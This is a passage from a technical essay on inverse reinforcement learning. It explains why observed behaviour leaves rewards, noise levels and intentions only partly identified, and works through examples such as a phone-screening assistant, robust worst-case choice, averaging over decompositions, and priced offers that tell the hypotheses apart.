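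If the predictions fail, refitting the rewards to recordings from both environments can help, provided the rewards stayed the same. More recordings from the original environment alone will not help. If no single set of rewards fits both environments, either the rewards changed with the environment or the model of the agent is wrong, for instance in its discount factor or in whether the agent anticipates its own switches.

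## Acting when several decompositions remain

After all five checks, several decompositions may still fit a recording equally well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the intended use.

| Use | Do the tied models agree? |
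|---|---|
| predicting undisturbed behaviour in the same setting | yes |
| doing a task for one known intention in the same setting | yes, if the models differ only by potential shaping or in the reward's scale |
| predicting behaviour after an option disappears | yes, if the component policies are known and the mixing law stays the same |
| predicting the response to a bonus of known size | yes, if the noise level is known too |
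| predicting the response to a percentage change in a cost | usually not |
| predicting behaviour under new transition probabilities | usually not |
| trading one intention against another on the person's behalf | usually not |

Several of these answers come from *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021), a study of which economic forecasts can still be made when the data do not determine payoffs. A firm's response to a fixed subsidy can still be predicted, but its response to a subsidy of 10 percent of its entry costs cannot, because the size of that subsidy depends on costs that the data do not determine. In the paper's model of American farmland, two sets of assumptions about switching costs predict the same long-run response to a lasting rise in crop returns, but responses in opposite directions to a higher cost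 of replanting, such as one caused by a fertiliser tax.

These results extend to hidden types, but only once the analyst knows each type's choice probabilities. Suppose mice at a junction go left, back and right with average probabilities of 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45, and the trial ends after one choice. If all the mice share one intention, blocking the right arm makes them go left 82 percent of the time. If half the mice have probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and half have (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), blocking it makes them go left 69 percent of the time.

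New transition probabilities are a bigger problem if the reward depends on where an action leads as well as on the action itself. Suppose a door opens on half of the mouse's attempts. Rewards of 2 for getting through and 0 for failing average 1 per attempt, as do rewards of 10 and −8, so the mouse behaves the same way under both. If the experimenter oils the door and it then opens 90 percent of the time, the averages become 1.8 and 8.2. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for rewards of this kind, the data place no limit on the average reward of any action whose transition probabilities have changed.

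Judging whether a change would make people better off is harder than predicting what they would do. Rawat and Rust say that economists infer preferences partly to make such judgements. But Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that models can predict the same behaviour under a new policy and still imply different effects on welfare.

### How much each intention matters

So far, the softmax policy has had a noise level of 1. With noise level τ, the agent chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), and V(s) = τ log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ). Multiplying both the reward and τ by ten multiplies every Q and V by ten, which leaves Q/τ, and therefore the policy, unchanged.

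Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, describe this ambiguity in two-player zero-sum games, where a careful player with little at stake looks the same as an erratic player with a lot at stake. They resolve it by assuming that the overall size of the reward is known. If the assumed size is wrong, their method still recovers the relative importance of the reward's features.

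When there is a single reward, knowing it up to scale is usually enough. Amin and Singh compare the choice of scale to counting in dollars or cents. With several intentions, however, each reward has its own unknown scale, and observing one intention at a time does not determine the rewards' relative scales.

Suppose an assistant can screen a person's phone calls for one hour a day, either while the person works or while they rest. The person has a work intention and a rest intention. When working, they choose a room without a phone over an otherwise identical room with one 88 percent of the time. When resting, they do so 73 percent of the time. Each choice affects only the next hour, so long-run values play no part. The log-odds are 2 and 1, so a quiet hour is worth twice the noise level at work and once the noise level at rest. Two decompositions fit these choices perfectly:

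| | Noise level at work | Quiet hour at work | Noise level at rest | Quiet hour at rest | Better hour to screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | work |
| B | 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 | rest |

Observing more room choices cannot distinguish A from B. Response times alone cannot either, because the drift-diffusion model scales rewards relative to the noise in the evidence, which may also differ between intentions.

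The share of time for which an intention is active does not give the missing exchange rate, because it depends on how long a goal takes to satisfy and how often the need returns, as well as on how much the agent cares. A thirsty mouse would spend less time seeking water if the port gave larger drops, but water would matter just as much to it. Weighting the rewards by these shares would not settle the example anyway. If the person works 80 percent of the time, the weighted values of a quiet hour are 1.6 for work and 0.2 for rest under A, but 1.6 and 2 under B.

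If an assistant can influence how long each intention lasts, the data also cannot determine whether it should encourage the person to want to work more often. Adding a constant to the work reward changes none of the person's choices within either intention, but it raises the value of every hour the person spends wanting to work.

### Values and planning

The noise level is only one part of how a person turns values into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls the whole process a planner, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The paper proves that any reward fits any behaviour if the analyst can choose the planner freely, since one planner returns the observed policy whatever the reward.

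Their other examples are less trivial. In one, a person is rewarded for doing whatever they in fact do, and pursues that reward perfectly. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also leaves behaviour unchanged. In the phone example, this gives a person who dislikes quiet and reliably picks the room they like less. Softmax models exclude this person only because they require a positive noise level.

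Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. A short program can construct each of these odd pairs from the policy, so each is nearly as simple as the simplest explanation of the behaviour. The reversed pair is about as simple as the original. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any reasonable account of a person's values and biases is more complex than the odd pairs. Their evidence is that human biases are intricate, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to read values from behaviour.

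This last step is weaker than the proof. The complexity of human values does not imply that anything simpler produces the same behaviour. If a reasonable account is the shortest description of how the behaviour arises, the odd pairs are slightly longer, because they have to include the policy that account generates. A preference for simplicity would then favour the reasonable account, but perhaps only weakly. If each extra bit of description halves an explanation's prior probability, one that is three bits longer is only eight times less probable.

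Choices are more ambiguous when the number of value systems is also unknown. Suppose a quiet hour is worth 2 both at work and at rest, but the person is tired when resting and has a noise level of 2 instead of 1. A single value system then produces both sets of choices, and the assistant's decision no longer matters. Tests that count component policies therefore do not establish the number of value systems, even when memory plays no part.

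The opposite error is also possible. The working person chooses the room with a phone 12 percent of the time. These choices could be mistakes, or they could come from a further intention, a wish for company, that is active 12 percent of the time. If the active intention is drawn independently for each choice, both explanations predict the same behaviour. By screening calls, the assistant would prevent mistakes in the first case but sometimes frustrate a real wish in the second.

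### Assumptions and further evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann respond to their own result by appealing to normative assumptions about what counts as a value or a mistake, which behaviour alone cannot establish. They note that people constantly judge one another's preferences and lapses, and often agree, so people must share some of these assumptions. A modest assumption would settle the phone example. Screening work calls is better whenever the noise level at rest is less than twice the noise level at work, so an analyst who is confident of that bound does not need to know the exact ratio.

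Estimating the noise level from the same choices still requires assumptions. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) simulates people with various biases and finds that, for some kinds of optimism, the softmax model fits badly under any reward. In those cases, adjusting the noise level does not reveal the true reward.

Evidence about an agent's internal reasoning can help to choose between decompositions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker with a strong hand. She may want to win money and be judging the odds from the cards. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have decided from his confident manner that he holds the better hand. Her reasoning differs between the two cases even though her action is the same, so an observer who could inspect that reasoning might be able to tell which is true, provided they understood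 what each part of it represented.

### Choosing for the worst case

If several decompositions remain, the assistant can prepare for the least favourable one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, develop this approach in four steps:

1. Collect every reward that is consistent with the evidence.
2. Define the loss from each possible decision under each of these rewards.
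3. Choose the decision whose largest loss is smallest.
4. Report that largest loss. If it is too high, gather more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee.

Unlike the criterion of Skalse and colleagues, the fourth step distinguishes a small disagreement between rewards from a disastrous one. To estimate how much better one policy is than another, the method finds the smallest and largest differences in value consistent with the evidence. It reports their midpoint as the estimate and half the gap between them as the maximum error.

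Lazzati and Metelli tested this on a simulated road where a person values three kinds of object differently. Six pieces of evidence, including a demonstration and several comparisons, limited the advantage of always steering right over always steering left to between −0.62 and 1.02. The method's estimate was 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82, and the true value was 0.39. An arbitrary reward that fitted the evidence could have given an error as large as 1.64.

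In the phone example, the method's result depends on how the analyst sets the scale. The table above gives B in units of the noise level at work. In units of the noise level at rest, a quiet hour under B is worth 0.2 at work and 1 at rest. This is still the same decomposition, and A does not change because its two noise levels are equal.

| | Largest loss from screening work | Largest loss from screening rest | Robust choice |
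|---|---|---|---|
| B in units of the noise at work | 8 | 1 | rest |
| B in units of the noise at rest | 0.8 | 1 | work |

The recommendation reverses even though the behaviour and the two explanations are unchanged. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) encounters a similar problem when measuring the distance between two reward functions, because the result depends on their arbitrary relative scale. Dividing each loss by the best value available under the same decomposition removes this dependence. Screening rest then loses at most 50 percent and screening work at most 80 percent, so screening rest is preferable. But treating a 50 percent loss as equally serious under every decomposition is a normative assumption too.

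Lazzati and Metelli require every reward to lie between 0 and 1, which avoids choosing units for each reward separately. If the noise levels can take any positive values, every pair of positive rewards within these limits fits the person's choices. The advantage of screening rest over screening work could be anything between −1 and 1, so the method's estimate is 0 with a maximum error of 1. The result would be the same if nobody had watched the person, which is a useful warning that the observations contain no information about the trade-off.

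If the assistant can divide the hour, the robust choice is 30 minutes for each intention, with a largest loss of 0.5. The split is even because of the limits on the rewards, not because of anything the person did. If the rest reward could be as high as 2, the robust choice would be 40 minutes for rest and 20 for work.

Allowing any planner weakens the guarantee, because the person might then dislike quiet. If each reward can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, no division of the hour guarantees a loss below 1, and screening no calls does equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that an agent that knows nothing about the reward cannot guarantee a loss below half the maximum. The example matches this result, since the largest possible loss is 2.

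### Averaging, asking and testing

Averaging over the remaining decompositions is less cautious, but it has the same problem with scale. Suppose the analyst gives A and B equal weight. With the noise at work as the unit, a quiet hour is worth 2 at work and 5.5 at rest. With the noise at rest as the unit, the values are 1.1 and 1, so the recommendation reverses again.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, identify another difficulty with averages. Treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely makes some policies more likely than others before anyone observes any behaviour. They construct alternatives that remove this unintended bias by treating policies evenly, but these alternatives do not show how much a person's rest matters compared with their work.

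The assistant could ask the person which hour to protect. The answer may depend on which intention is active at the time, so it helps to ask once during work and once during rest. If the answers agree, the assistant can reasonably follow them. If they differ, someone has to decide which answer should count, because more observations of the same kind will not settle it. Answers can also shift for trivial reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research from 1983 in which people's stated views depended on the order of the questions.

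A better-designed observation can sometimes replace the question. Suppose the working person is indifferent between the two rooms when the one with a phone comes with $4. A quiet working hour is then worth $4 under both decompositions. If a dollar is worth the same to the person in both intentions, a quiet hour at rest is worth $2 under A and $20 under B. The assistant can offer the resting person $10 to take the room with a phone. The probability that they accept is 98 percent under A and 38 percent under B. A single refusal would favour B by about 35 to 1, but even years of watching the person choose between the original rooms would not help distinguish A from B.

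The offer relies on the assumption that money provides a common unit. If a dollar also mattered ten times as much to the person at rest, the noise level, the value of quiet and the value of money would all scale together, and the person would choose exactly as A predicts. But it is easier to ask the person whether $10 means the same to them in the evening as at work than to ask for the noise level of their decisions.
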